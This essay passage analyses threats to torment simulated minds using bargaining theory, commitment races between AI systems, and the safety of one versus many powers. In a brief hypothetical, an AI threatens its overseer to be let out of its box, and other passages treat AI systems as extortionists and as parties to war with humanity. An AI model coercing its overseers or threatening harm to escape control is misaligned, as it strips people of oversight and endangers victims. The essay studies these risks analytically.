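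Who cares about simulated minds matters as well as how much they care. If concern for simulated minds spread thinly across the world, as concern for animals has, a threatener would again face many scattered people with little to concede. If one country or powerful company came to care about them and its competitors didn't, the competitors could use that concern against it. Persuading a government to care about simulated minds could therefore protect those minds from neglect at home but also make them more useful to the government's rivals as victims.

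## Why would a rational power carry out such a threat?

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat only adds to the threatener's losses, and both sides would have done better to make a deal beforehand. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. They can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split between $31 and $69. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders whose soldiers and citizens bear the burden of war for them. He finds three things that could keep rational states from agreeing on such a split: hidden information, agreements that nobody can enforce, and indivisible prizes.

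A state that goes to war might at least win the $100, but a threatener wins nothing by tormenting simulated minds. Fearon's explanations can therefore show why a threatener and its target fail to agree, but not why the threatener then carries out the threat instead of giving up. It would do so only if it had bound itself in advance, as Alice did with her timer, or if it cared what other targets would conclude.

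### Hidden information

States may disagree about who would win a war. If both of Fearon's states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them both. They may also agree about their relative strength but misjudge how much the other will endure. They could clear up either mistake by talking if they could believe each other, but a state that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its resolve. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

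A power that threatens to cause suffering may not know how much its target cares about preventing it. Suppose Alice can bind herself to any demand, and would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat. She thinks Bob is equally likely to be willing to give up 100 units to prevent the suffering or only 40. If she demands 40, he will agree in either case. If she demands 100, she has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 5, which is worth 47.5 on average. She therefore demands 100 and carries out the threat half the time. If she would lose 50 by carrying it out, the larger demand would be worth only 25 on average, so she would demand 40 and never carry out the threat. Fearon shows more generally that a state that can't learn how much its rival would lose by fighting will usually run some risk of war for a better outcome, provided it wouldn't lose too much by fighting itself.

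Bob can't solve the problem by telling Alice how much he cares, because even if he would pay 100, he would have reason to claim that he would pay only 40. In this example, the victims suffer when Bob cares less about them than Alice hoped. A target whose concern was strong and well known would lose more to extortion, but a threatener would be less likely to misjudge how much it would pay.

Fearon adds that a signal is informative only if sending it involves enough loss or risk that a less resolute state might not want to. States therefore mobilise troops or stake their reputations, and sometimes risk war, to be believed. Similarly, a power threatening to create suffering could torment a few minds to show that it was serious, and its target could let this happen to show that it was unmoved.

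Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that hidden information accounts poorly for long wars, because enemies who have fought for several years usually know each other's strength and resolve. He also thinks it misdescribes Britain's decision to fight Germany, because in that case better information made war more likely. During the 1930s the British were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions to find out. They fought once they were fairly confident that nothing they were willing to concede would satisfy him.

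Even where hidden information does matter, observers can't use it to predict which disputes will end badly. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If the same is true of threats, it may be possible to say what makes a power more likely to carry out a threat, but not to predict which threats it will carry out.

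### Agreements that will not hold

A target may refuse a demand it could meet because conceding wouldn't end the dispute. Fearon's main example of this is a rising power that would promise to stay moderate later to avoid an attack now. With no authority above the states, nobody can hold it to that promise. Its declining rival may then attack first, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other is stronger.

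In a version of this model where both states are very patient and know everything about each other, Powell finds that the declining state prefers war if

Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*),

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights when it expects its rival's chance of winning to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Powell concludes that large, sudden shifts in power are the dangerous ones.

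Giving in to extortion can shift power toward the threatener. If the target hands over territory or computing power, the threatener can demand more next time. Powell cites the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich and the Golan Heights in 1967 as stakes that would strengthen whoever held them in later disputes. A target that expects a series of growing demands has a reason to refuse the first one, even if it is small. If the target refuses and the threatener has already committed itself to carrying out the threat, the victims suffer.

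Powell also describes a case in which power doesn't shift. A state may decide that maintaining enough forces indefinitely to deter its rival would cost more than trying once to eliminate the threat. A power whose rival held simulated minds hostage might, for the same reason, attack the rival's computers. The rival would then have to use its hostages quickly or lose them.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, and expects hidden information and unenforceable agreements to be bigger problems than they are between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret how the systems reason, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI system could also become much stronger in a short time through more computing power or self-improvement. Two rival AI powers might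 understand each other better than people understand either of them, but sudden jumps in capability would be as much of a problem for them.

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems might find it hard to limit a war between them. Enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians, cities and prisoners because each side has some of its own to protect. An AI system might have no civilians or cities, in which case humans would have little to offer in exchange for restraint. Threats of suffering would raise the same problem if one side cared about the potential victims and the other had nobody it wanted to protect.

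### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and having the candidates take turns was an unlikely compromise. Fearon accepts that such disputes could make war rational, but doubts that this happens often. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and Mafia families have avoided costly internal wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

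Powell goes further and argues that drawing lots works in principle for any indivisible prize. Clifton illustrates this with two countries that trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory they both want is worth 100 units, the first country would win a war 60% of the time, and war would cost each country 20. Fighting is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they run the simulator once and give the territory to whoever wins, the same odds are worth 60 and 40, so each side saves the 20 units that war would have cost. (If simulated soldiers could suffer, the designers would have to leave them out.)

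The loser might still refuse to hand over the territory. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser has to accept the ruling. He therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of unenforceable agreements, which leaves two explanations of war instead of three.

Extortionists mostly want things they can divide, such as money, territory or computers. The AI that demands to be let out of its box is an exception, because Dave can't let it halfway out. Dave and the AI could draw lots, but if the AI lost, it could make the same threat again the next day, and if Dave lost, he could keep the box shut anyway. By Powell's argument, they would fail to reach a deal because they couldn't trust each other, rather than because freedom is indivisible.

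### When both sides stand firm

Each side might also commit itself without knowing that the other is doing the same. Game theorists study this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Clifton's version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. When the game represents a threat, not swerving stands for the threatener's commitment to carry out the threat or the target's commitment to refuse.

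Suppose the other driver stands firm with probability *p*. Swerving is then worth −*p* on average, and standing firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1. If both drivers stand firm with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing strategy, and they crash 1% of the time. This is called a mixed equilibrium, because each driver chooses at random between two actions.

The calculation also works if the crash is worse for one side than for the other. Let it cost the threatener *L*ₐ and the target *L*ₜ, both greater than 1. The threatener is indifferent between its options if the target stands firm with probability 1/*L*ₐ, and the target is indifferent if the threatener does so with probability 1/*L*ₜ. Both therefore stand firm with probability

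1/(*L*ₐ × *L*ₜ).

Now let *S* be the suffering of the victims if the threatener carries out the threat, and suppose that the target's only loss is the share *k* of that suffering that it feels, so that *L*ₜ = *kS*. Multiplying *S* by the chance that both stand firm gives the expected suffering:

*S* × 1/(*L*ₐ × *kS*) = 1/(*k* × *L*ₐ).

The size of the threat cancels out, as some invented numbers show.

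| Case | *k* | *S* | *L*ₐ | Chance that both stand firm | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton's payoffs | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| A threat 1,000 times larger | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 10 |
| The same large threat, but the target cares a tenth as much | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 100 |
| The same large threat, but execution costs the threatener less | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.005% | 50 |

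In this model, expected suffering is high when the target gives little weight to the victims' suffering and the threatener can carry out the threat at little loss to itself. It falls quickly if the threatener minds the suffering at all. In the second row, a threatener that felt just one hundred-thousandth of it would lose another 10 units in a crash, which would halve the expected suffering. The larger threat also produces a disaster that is 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times worse, a difference that matters to people worried about worst cases but doesn't show up in the averages.

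The formula is an unreliable guide, however. Each side's odds of standing firm depend only on what would make the other side indifferent between standing firm and yielding. If the target cares more about the victims' suffering, the threatener stands firm less often, while the target stands firm exactly as often as before. Real governments are unlikely to choose their odds this way. The result is also sensitive to small changes in belief, since a driver who thinks the other will stand firm 9% of the time instead of 10% does best to stand firm every time.

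The same game has two more equilibria. In each, one driver always swerves and the other never does, so they never crash. But if each driver expects the equilibrium that suits him, neither swerves and they crash. The same payoffs can therefore produce a crash rate of 0%, 1% or 100%. They also fit threats only roughly, because an extortionist who backs down may lose very little. The example about hidden information gives a better reason to worry about indifferent targets and threateners who lose little by carrying out a threat, because both raised the danger there too, and that example doesn't rely on a mixed equilibrium.

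### Reputation and stubborn bargainers

A threatener that hasn't bound itself may still follow through to make its later threats more credible. If pressing the button costs Alice $500 and convinces one future target to pay $1,000, she gains $500 overall. Fearon notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts by the United States to protect its reputation. He also suggests that a small nation or group, such as the Finns or the Chechens, may fight a losing war so that others will think it hard to subjugate. Targets of extortion likewise have reason to refuse, because doing so can discourage later threats.

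A reputation for ruthlessness can also backfire. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann says that mafia members and school bullies may gain respect by carrying out threats, but that extortionists also make everyone else less cooperative and lose the chance to trade with their targets. He expects the effect on reputation to hurt the threatener in most cases, though he considers this far from clear.

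Reputation matters only if others can't be sure what kind of agent they are dealing with. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, therefore added a small chance that either bargainer is a stubborn type who never accepts less than a fixed share. A rational bargainer then has a reason to imitate a stubborn one. In lecture notes with the same title, Levin (2006) likens the result to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in a paper also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the idea in the laboratory. When they introduced stubborn bargainers, the other participants imitated them.

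Suppose two rivals each insist on 60 of 100 units, and each loses 10% of the value of a deal by waiting a year. A rival that gives in now gets 40 units, so it loses 4 by waiting a year. If the other side gives in, it gains 20 more, so holding out is worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 20% chance of giving in within the year. In equilibrium, each pretender gives in at about this rate, and the standoff lasts around two and a half years on average.

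These demands are fixed for simplicity. In the full model, the bargainers choose which stubborn type to imitate, and Abreu and Gul find that delay and waste disappear as truly stubborn types become extremely rare. This result is reassuring if rational powers are nearly certain that they face other rational powers, but less so if, as Clifton warns, human overseers or AI systems trained by evolutionary methods bargain by rules of thumb that don't resemble rational calculation.

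In ordinary bargaining, the parties lose only time while they wait. Abreu and Pearce extended the theory to repeated games in which the parties can act against each other in the meantime. When stubborn types are rare, a player can secure almost the share that Nash's theory of threats assigns to it by demanding that share and carrying out its threat until the other side concedes. If the threat is to torment simulated minds, those minds suffer until the standoff ends, even if it ends in a deal.

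### Racing to commit

In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees him do it in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage could push powerful agents to commit themselves too early if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will make threats it expects to work, and will give in to a credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before it learns that a rival has already done so.

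In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit, before they meet, to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows to be bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

Two reasonable standards for dividing resources can clash. Suppose A and B have 100 units to share, but B has no use for more than 50. With no threats, Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, they demand a total of 117 units. Each will see the other as a bully, even though neither meant to extort anything.

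Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might foresee this and still not wait. They would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each gains by committing sooner, while it still knows less. He gives two replies to the objection that threats and costly fights are rare in human society: an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, whereas people seldom manage to keep a lifelong vow, and humans also threaten and fight one another more under anarchy. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

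A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent could escape the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and conceded that such races may remain a serious problem. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. A and B's 17 units might be such an overlap. The proposal would then limit the damage from a race but not prevent it.

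Several threateners could also compete for one target. Baumann calls this a threat auction, where extortionists try to outbid each other with worse threats. Suppose ten people have a button like Alice's and each demands $1,000 from Bob. Paying them all would cost him all of his $10,000, and if an eleventh appeared he couldn't pay everyone, so somebody might press a button whatever he did. Baumann tentatively doubts that such auctions work very well, because a target who faces many demands has more reason to adopt a policy of never paying. That policy protects Bob only if the extortionists learn of it before they commit to carrying out their threats.

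### Would it help if rivals could read each other's minds?

Future AI systems might be able to inspect one another's code, which would remove some of the reasons for carrying out threats. In the example about hidden information, Alice could see that Bob would pay only 40 units and demand no more. She would extort him more reliably, but without hurting anyone. Inspection wouldn't remove the problem of shifting power, because the states in Powell's models already know everything about each other.

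Transparency's effect on commitments is harder to judge. Clifton observes that a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device, so transparency can prevent a dangerous commitment before it is complete. But it also makes completed commitments more useful, because a country has little reason to bind itself to a threat if its rival can't see that it has done so.

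Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse, and so make no threat. But the target might just as plausibly foresee that the threatener will follow through, and so give in. He finds no obvious solution, although the prisoner's dilemma has one. In that game, each agent can adopt a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, and both prefer the result to mutual betrayal. With a threat, the two peaceful outcomes favour different sides, so the agents can read each other's programs and still not know which of them has to adapt.

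If only one side can predict the other, that side may be at a disadvantage. Baumann mentions an argument about an AI that can predict humans perfectly but remains opaque to them. A human who makes a binding commitment knows that the AI will see it and have to take it into account. The AI can't use the same tactic, because the human can't verify what it has committed to.

How agents respond also depends on their decision theory, meaning how they think a choice should be judged. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. A threatener of this kind would need something like Alice's timer to be believed, and a target of this kind would give in if the threat was credible enough. Other theories also take into account that an opponent may have predicted the decision. On those theories, refusing can be the better policy even when giving in looks better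 at the time, because a threatener that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat.

The example of Alice and Bob shows how accurate the prediction has to be. Suppose Alice threatens Bob only if she predicts that he will pay, and always presses the button if he refuses. If she predicts correctly 95% of the time, a policy of paying costs him $950 on average, because he pays her $1,000 demand 95% of the time. A policy of refusing costs him $500 on average, because she wrongly threatens him 5% of the time and then destroys his $10,000. Refusing is the better policy whenever her accuracy is above about 91%. The more accurate she is, the fewer threats she carries out against a Bob who refuses, and she would carry out none if she were always right.

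This calculation assumes that Alice adapts to Bob. She could instead adopt a policy of threatening him no matter what she reads, in the hope that he will foresee this and decide to pay. If he has a policy of refusing no matter what he foresees, she presses the button. Baumann notes that an agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Philosophers call this reasoning updateless, because the agent sticks to the policy that seemed best before it learned about its situation. The same reasoning could also lead an agent to renounce extortion, since before it knew its position it was as likely to be the target as the threatener.

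Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless means making many commitments at once, possibly before the agent has thought them through. Mutual inspection is most useful before powers make these commitments. If two powers could inspect each other only afterward, they would learn that both were about to stand firm, but neither could back down.

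## Does the danger depend on how many powers there are?

A unified controller has no rival by definition, but it may still have subjects, ambitious insiders and distant neighbours, and it may have had enemies before it won. Schelling's distinction between seizing things and hurting people helps to show when any of them would bring threats back, since a power has reason to threaten when it wants something it can't simply take.

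### Ruling subjects by fear

A controller can take land or computers from its subjects. It is harder to make people obey when it can't watch them all the time, so it may try to frighten them into obeying. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes how many twentieth-century dictators publicised their brutality for this purpose. Muammar Gaddafi boasted that his opponents had been "executed on television". Francisco Franco used a special sentence, loosely translated as strangulation by garrotte with press coverage, for prisoners whose fate he wanted people to hear about.

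Guriev and Treisman explain this partly by weak policing. A state that is unlikely to detect disloyalty has to make up for it with horrifying punishments. Suppose disobedience is worth 1 unit to a subject. If the police catch one offender in 100, the punishment must cause a loss of more than 100 units to deter him. If they catch everyone, a loss of slightly more than 1 unit is enough, and if they can stop the act beforehand, they don't need a punishment at all. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton perpetually stable. With those technologies, it would have little need for terror, although controlling people's minds could itself be horrific.

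Dictators have already become less violent. Guriev and Treisman studied leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled non-democracies for at least five years. Of the leaders who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for leaders who started in the 1970s to 16% for those who started in the 2000s. Newer autocrats mostly try to convince citizens that they are competent, and hide the violence they still use because it would spoil that impression.

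This trend may be weak evidence about how a world state would behave. Guriev and Treisman attribute it mainly to better education, but they think foreign ties and the global human rights movement have also made visible repression riskier. A world state would have no foreign critics. Ordinary dictators also have to consider what will happen to them after they lose power. Within a year of leaving office, 36% of those with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman don't claim that the killings caused the difference. A controller that expected to rule forever could ignore the risk of punishment after leaving office.

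A unified controller could have people to threaten, especially if it could punish them but not watch them. A controller that could impose its will without threats would have much less reason to make them.

### Insiders and successors

Few dictators can rule without generals, officials or a party. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 316 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 cases where he could establish how it happened, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. A dictator who is forced out has therefore usually lost to people who helped him govern. The count excludes dictators who died naturally in office or left by the rules, so insiders may not have removed most dictators overall.

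Politics inside a dictatorship, as Svolik describes it, closely resembles a multipolar world. Nobody can enforce an agreement between the dictator and his allies, and either side may turn to violence. The allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. A few dictators, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, become so powerful that their allies can no longer make this threat credibly. Stalin was one of them after the purges.

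An established autocrat who ruled the whole world would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A ruling group might too, if it could reliably settle its own disputes. If it couldn't, one faction might threaten people or simulated minds that another faction cared about, as a rival state might. Svolik thinks councils with regular meetings and formal rules make this kind of conflict less likely, because they let a dictator's allies see what he is doing before a misunderstanding escalates.

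Even an established autocrat eventually dies, and rivals may then fight over the succession. Hafez al-Assad spent his last years eliminating people who might challenge his son Bashar for the Syrian presidency. An AI controller might never die, but if it governed through many copies or subordinate systems, it would have to keep them from developing aims of their own.

### Neighbours it can't reach

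Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect one another. An alien civilisation within reach of Earth would be a potential rival, just as an independent space colony would.

A civilisation might also be close enough to send messages but too far away to fight. Suppose one lies 1,000 light years from Earth and threatens to create suffering minds on its own computers unless Earth's controller meets a demand. The controller couldn't rescue the victims or stop the threatener by force. But it couldn't check that the victims existed either, and it would have little to offer except information or a promise to leave certain stars alone. The threatener would have to wait at least 2,000 years for an answer. This is a remote possibility, since astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation, but a controller could rule it out only if it were alone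 in a very large region of space.

Acausal threats would occur between agents that can never exchange a signal, so each would have to predict the other's behaviour by reasoning about it or simulating it. A distant agent might decide to create suffering if it predicted that the controller would refuse a demand. The controller, predicting this, might comply.

An agent that follows causal decision theory would ignore such a threat, because nothing it did could affect the distant agent. An agent that took the distant agent's predictions into account might respond to it, but would first have to pick out one threatener from all the possible ones, which might want opposite things. If one would punish it for building more computers and another for building fewer, it couldn't satisfy both, and it would have no evidence about which one existed. It could also adopt a policy of refusing, as it could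 against a nearby rival that predicts its choices. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that such agents have a reason not to make threats themselves. If an agent believes that others reason as it does, its own decision to extort makes it more likely that they will extort it.

The possibility of acausal threats has little bearing on whether power should be divided, because a distant agent could reason about one of many powers on Earth as easily as about a single controller.

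### Threats on the way to unity

A shift from many powers to one would probably include a period in which one power was clearly winning. Clifton initially preferred a single dominant actor, but that preference didn't extend to this period, when the other powers would still have something to bargain with and would know they were about to lose it.

Powell's model of declining states suggests how dangerous this period could be. Suppose two powers are evenly matched, but one expects the other's chance of victory to rise soon from 50 to 100 percent. By Powell's formula, the declining power prefers war now if war would destroy less than a third of what they are fighting over. If the leading power cared about simulated minds, the declining power could instead threaten to torment them unless the leader stopped advancing. The leader could also use threats to make its rivals submit without a fight.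 Bostrom warned against creating a singleton by force, but added that trying to prevent one can also be risky.

The dangers of a struggle for unity would end once one power had won, whereas rivals in a lasting multipolar world could go on threatening one another. Suppose the struggle had a 10% chance of producing one catastrophic executed threat, and a world that stayed divided had a 1% chance of producing one each century. The divided world's accumulated risk would exceed the struggle's after about ten centuries. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the winner stays in control and makes no such threats itself. If unity broke down after 200 years, the world would have taken a 10% risk to avoid a risk of about 2%.

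### Who is watching

With three or more powers, a threat against one can also influence the others. Stuart Armstrong discusses this in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He uses "extortion" to mean demanding something from a target and threatening to hurt it if it refuses, and "brinkmanship" to mean threatening to wreck a deal that both sides want unless the other side offers better terms. He admits that these aren't quite the ordinary meanings.

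Suppose Alice extorts twenty people, demanding $1,000 from each, and it costs her $500 to destroy one person's money. One of them refuses. If she destroys his money and the other nineteen then pay, she makes $18,500. Armstrong points out that she might even hope for one refusal, since a single example could make everyone else pay in full. A target who has convinced her that he will never give in is therefore not safe, because hurting him is still useful as a warning to the others.

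Now suppose Alice is negotiating business deals with the same twenty people. If she wrecks one deal because the terms weren't generous enough, the other nineteen will learn that she is a bad partner and offer her fewer and worse deals. Unlike targets of extortion, they can protect themselves by refusing to deal with her.

Extortion also depends on how many agents stand on each side.

| Threateners | Targets | Armstrong's example | How he expects extortion to go |
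|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The United States and the Soviet Union | Unpredictable, and no different from brinkmanship |
| One | Many | A protection racket | It works well and is hard to resist |
| Many | One | A government facing many terrorist groups | The target refuses, so that others aren't encouraged |
| Many | Many | None | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable patterns |

Each rival power can both make threats and be threatened, so a world with many powers belongs in the last row. Each wants to show the others that it carries out its own threats and never gives in to theirs. Armstrong observes that one power may then attack another for reasons unrelated to that target.

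The two tactics are harder to tell apart in practice. A reader raised the case of Walmart, a huge buyer that can force low prices on its suppliers by walking away from deals. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, because a supplier with only one possible buyer is ruined if that buyer refuses. The distinction therefore depends on whether the target can manage without the threatener, and rival powers that rely on each other for food or computer chips might not be able to.

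Armstrong's treatment of the Cold War is also too simple. He is right that neither superpower had an audience of comparable power, but the United States may have fought in Korea and Vietnam partly to impress weaker countries. Two powers that expect to deal with each other for centuries also have reason to protect their reputations, since each will remember how the last threat ended. More powers make a larger audience, but reputation can matter even when there are only two.

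### Counting the pairs

If there are *N* powers, each can threaten the *N* − 1 others, which makes *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of threatener and target. Two powers make 2 pairs and ten make 90. But each power is also smaller when there are more of them, so the number of pairs is a weaker argument against having many powers than it seems. If they divide all resources equally, each target holds only 1/*N* of the total.

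If the size of a threat depends on what the target has to lose, each pair should count in proportion to the target's share. The total is then *N*(*N* − 1)/*N*, or *N* − 1. If the size also depends on how much the threatener can spend on causing harm, each pair should count in proportion to both shares. The total is then *N*(*N* − 1)/*N*², or 1 − 1/*N*.

| Powers | Ordered pairs | Weighted by the target's share | Weighted by both shares |
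|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 0.99 |

The danger keeps growing as powers are added if we weight it by the target's share alone. If we also weight it by the threatener's share, two powers already create half the maximum danger, and a hundred create only about twice as much as two. Which weighting is better depends on the resources needed to cause terrible suffering. If tormenting vast numbers of simulated minds took very little computation, a small power could do it as well as a large one, so its small share would do little to reduce the danger.

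Both weightings also assume, without good reason, that the chance of an executed threat within any given pair stays the same however many powers there are. If that chance is 9% when there are two powers and 0.2% when there are ten, the expected number of executed threats is 0.18 in both worlds. The chance per pair might well fall as the number of powers grows, because most powers have no quarrel with most others, but it might also rise, because each power would understand its rivals less well and have more onlookers to impress.

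If each power has an independent 5% chance of being ruthless enough to carry out monstrous threats, the chance that at least one is ruthless is about 10% with two powers, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred. But the expected share of the world's resources in ruthless hands is 5% in every case. Dividing those resources among more powers therefore raises the chance that a ruthless power holds some of them, while making it less likely that one holds most of them.

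### Standing together

Many powers would be safer than these counts suggest if they protected one another, which is more likely when their values overlap. Baumann observes that if a threat targets something several powers care about, all of them have reason to retaliate, and the threatener may care about it too. One's safety therefore depends more on how much one's values overlap with those of powerful agents than on how many agents share them exactly. Persuading others to share one's concerns could help, but he warns that it could also make those concerns a more attractive target.

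Powers could also object to extortion itself, whatever harm was threatened. Baumann thinks this would be especially valuable to agents with unusual values, because nobody else would mind the particular harm being threatened. One example is a power that cares about simulated minds when its neighbours don't. But agents who condemn extortion may still approve of retaliation, which can hurt the same victims.

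A coalition can make threats riskier, as the example of Alice and Bob shows. When Bob could destroy $2,000 of Alice's money in return, she had to be more than 71% sure that he would pay before it was worth demanding $1,000. Now suppose there are ten people instead of Bob, each of whom has $1,000 and can destroy $200 of Alice's money. She demands $100 from one of them, and destroying that person's money would cost her $50. If she carries out the threat and only her target retaliates, she loses another $200, so she still has to be more than 71% sure of being paid. If all ten retaliate, she loses $2,050 in total and has to be more than 95% sure.

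She could threaten all ten at once, with a single button she will press unless they all pay. Each might keep his money and hope the others will pay enough to satisfy her. Each might also worry that he will pay and lose everything anyway because somebody else refused. Baumann thinks this could make a group harder to extort than one person with the same resources. He is not confident, and suggests joining together might work better than splitting up.

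Each member of a coalition would rather let the others do the punishing. In Baumann's example, Bob's button also destroyed $1,000 of his own money, so each of the ten would lose $100 by using their share of the button. When Alice threatens one of them, the other nine could each keep their $100 by not joining in the punishment. If all nine do, Alice can extort the ten one at a time.

Baumann compares measures against extortion to a public goods game, in which everybody benefits from a contribution but only the contributor gives anything up. For example, ten powers might each be able to spend 10 units on punishing threateners, with each contribution saving every power 3 units of losses from future threats. If all ten contribute, each ends up 20 units ahead. But a power gets back only 3 of the 10 units it contributes, so it does better by leaving the work to the others, and if they all reason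 this way, nobody punishes threateners. A power that was especially vulnerable to threats, and saved 12 units from each contribution, would contribute whatever the others did. Baumann therefore expects the most vulnerable agents to do the most. They may not be strong enough to punish threateners alone, and a power that is sure it will make threats but never face them has no reason to help.

Repeated dealings could reduce free-riding, since powers that failed to help others could expect no help later. For example, two potential targets might pledge to defend each other. But such pledges can also draw more powers into a conflict, which is one reason scholars of international relations disagree about whether a world with more powers is safer.

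### Two great powers or several?

The classic papers on this question disagree. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become less common as a system moved towards several powers. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, thought two powers were safer.

Deutsch and Singer thought a system with more powers would be more stable, for two main reasons. First, when there are only two sides, every dispute sets the same enemies against each other, whereas with more powers an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. Second, each power has to divide its attention among several rivals instead of concentrating on one. If there are six powers, each has five rivals to watch, and an arms race against any one of them is less likely to get out of control.

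Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from divided attention, because a government watching five rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them. His example was the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could strike back after a nuclear attack. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz (2000) still argued that competition among several powers is more complicated because they are less certain of one another's capabilities.

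Deutsch and Singer were measuring something slightly different from what concerns people who worry about threats of suffering. They counted a system as stable only if no single nation came to dominate it, so the peaceful creation of a singleton would be a failure of stability even if it ended threats between rivals.

Twenty years later, Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* tested both views on wars among major powers between 1816 and 1965. He argued that the debate had confused how power is distributed with how countries line up against one another. In the Second World War, for example, countries formed two hostile camps, but power was spread among several strong states. By the early 1970s, two superpowers dominated Europe, but its countries were no longer so sharply divided into blocs.

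Wayman found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, probably because neither needed its allies enough to let them drag it into a fight. In 1914, by contrast, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia because it felt it couldn't risk losing its ally. But war was more likely when alliances formed two hostile blocs, because few countries were left to mediate and few had friends on both sides. The effect on the size of wars appeared in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the effect of alliances appeared only in the twentieth and seemed to be absent or reversed in the nineteenth.

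This partly reconciles the two sides, but the evidence is thin. Wayman's results are correlations, and his data include only the first twenty years of the Cold War. Much of the support for the idea that two powers are safe comes from the Cold War, and it is hard to separate the effect of having only two powers from the effect of their nuclear weapons.

The evidence also concerns wars, so its lessons for threats of suffering depend on whether the reasons behind it still apply. Waltz's point about misjudgement applies fairly well. A threatener that has studied one rival for decades probably knows what that rival will concede to spare simulated minds. One that faces twenty rivals may guess wrong more often, demand too much and carry out its threat. The restraint that superpowers can impose on allies applies less well, because it worked on countries that needed to move armies or ships. A small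 ally that could torment simulated minds in a data centre at home would be harder to stop. Mediators and cross-cutting friendships should still be valuable, since both help rivals find a deal before anyone is committed to a threat.

### Norms strong enough to stop threats

This suggests that the number of powers matters less than whether anything reliably stops them from carrying out threats. A shared norm against threats could do this in principle, but making it reliable would require a lot of control.

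The powers would have to find out about secret threats, and perhaps inspect any computer large enough to run suffering minds. They would have to punish even the strongest offender, though each would be tempted to leave that to the others. They would have to stop any member from leaving, and any newcomer from becoming strong enough to ignore them. An arrangement that could do all this could fend off nearly any challenge to itself, which is half of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It would meet the other half only if the powers also used it to control matters such as taxation to a sufficient degree.

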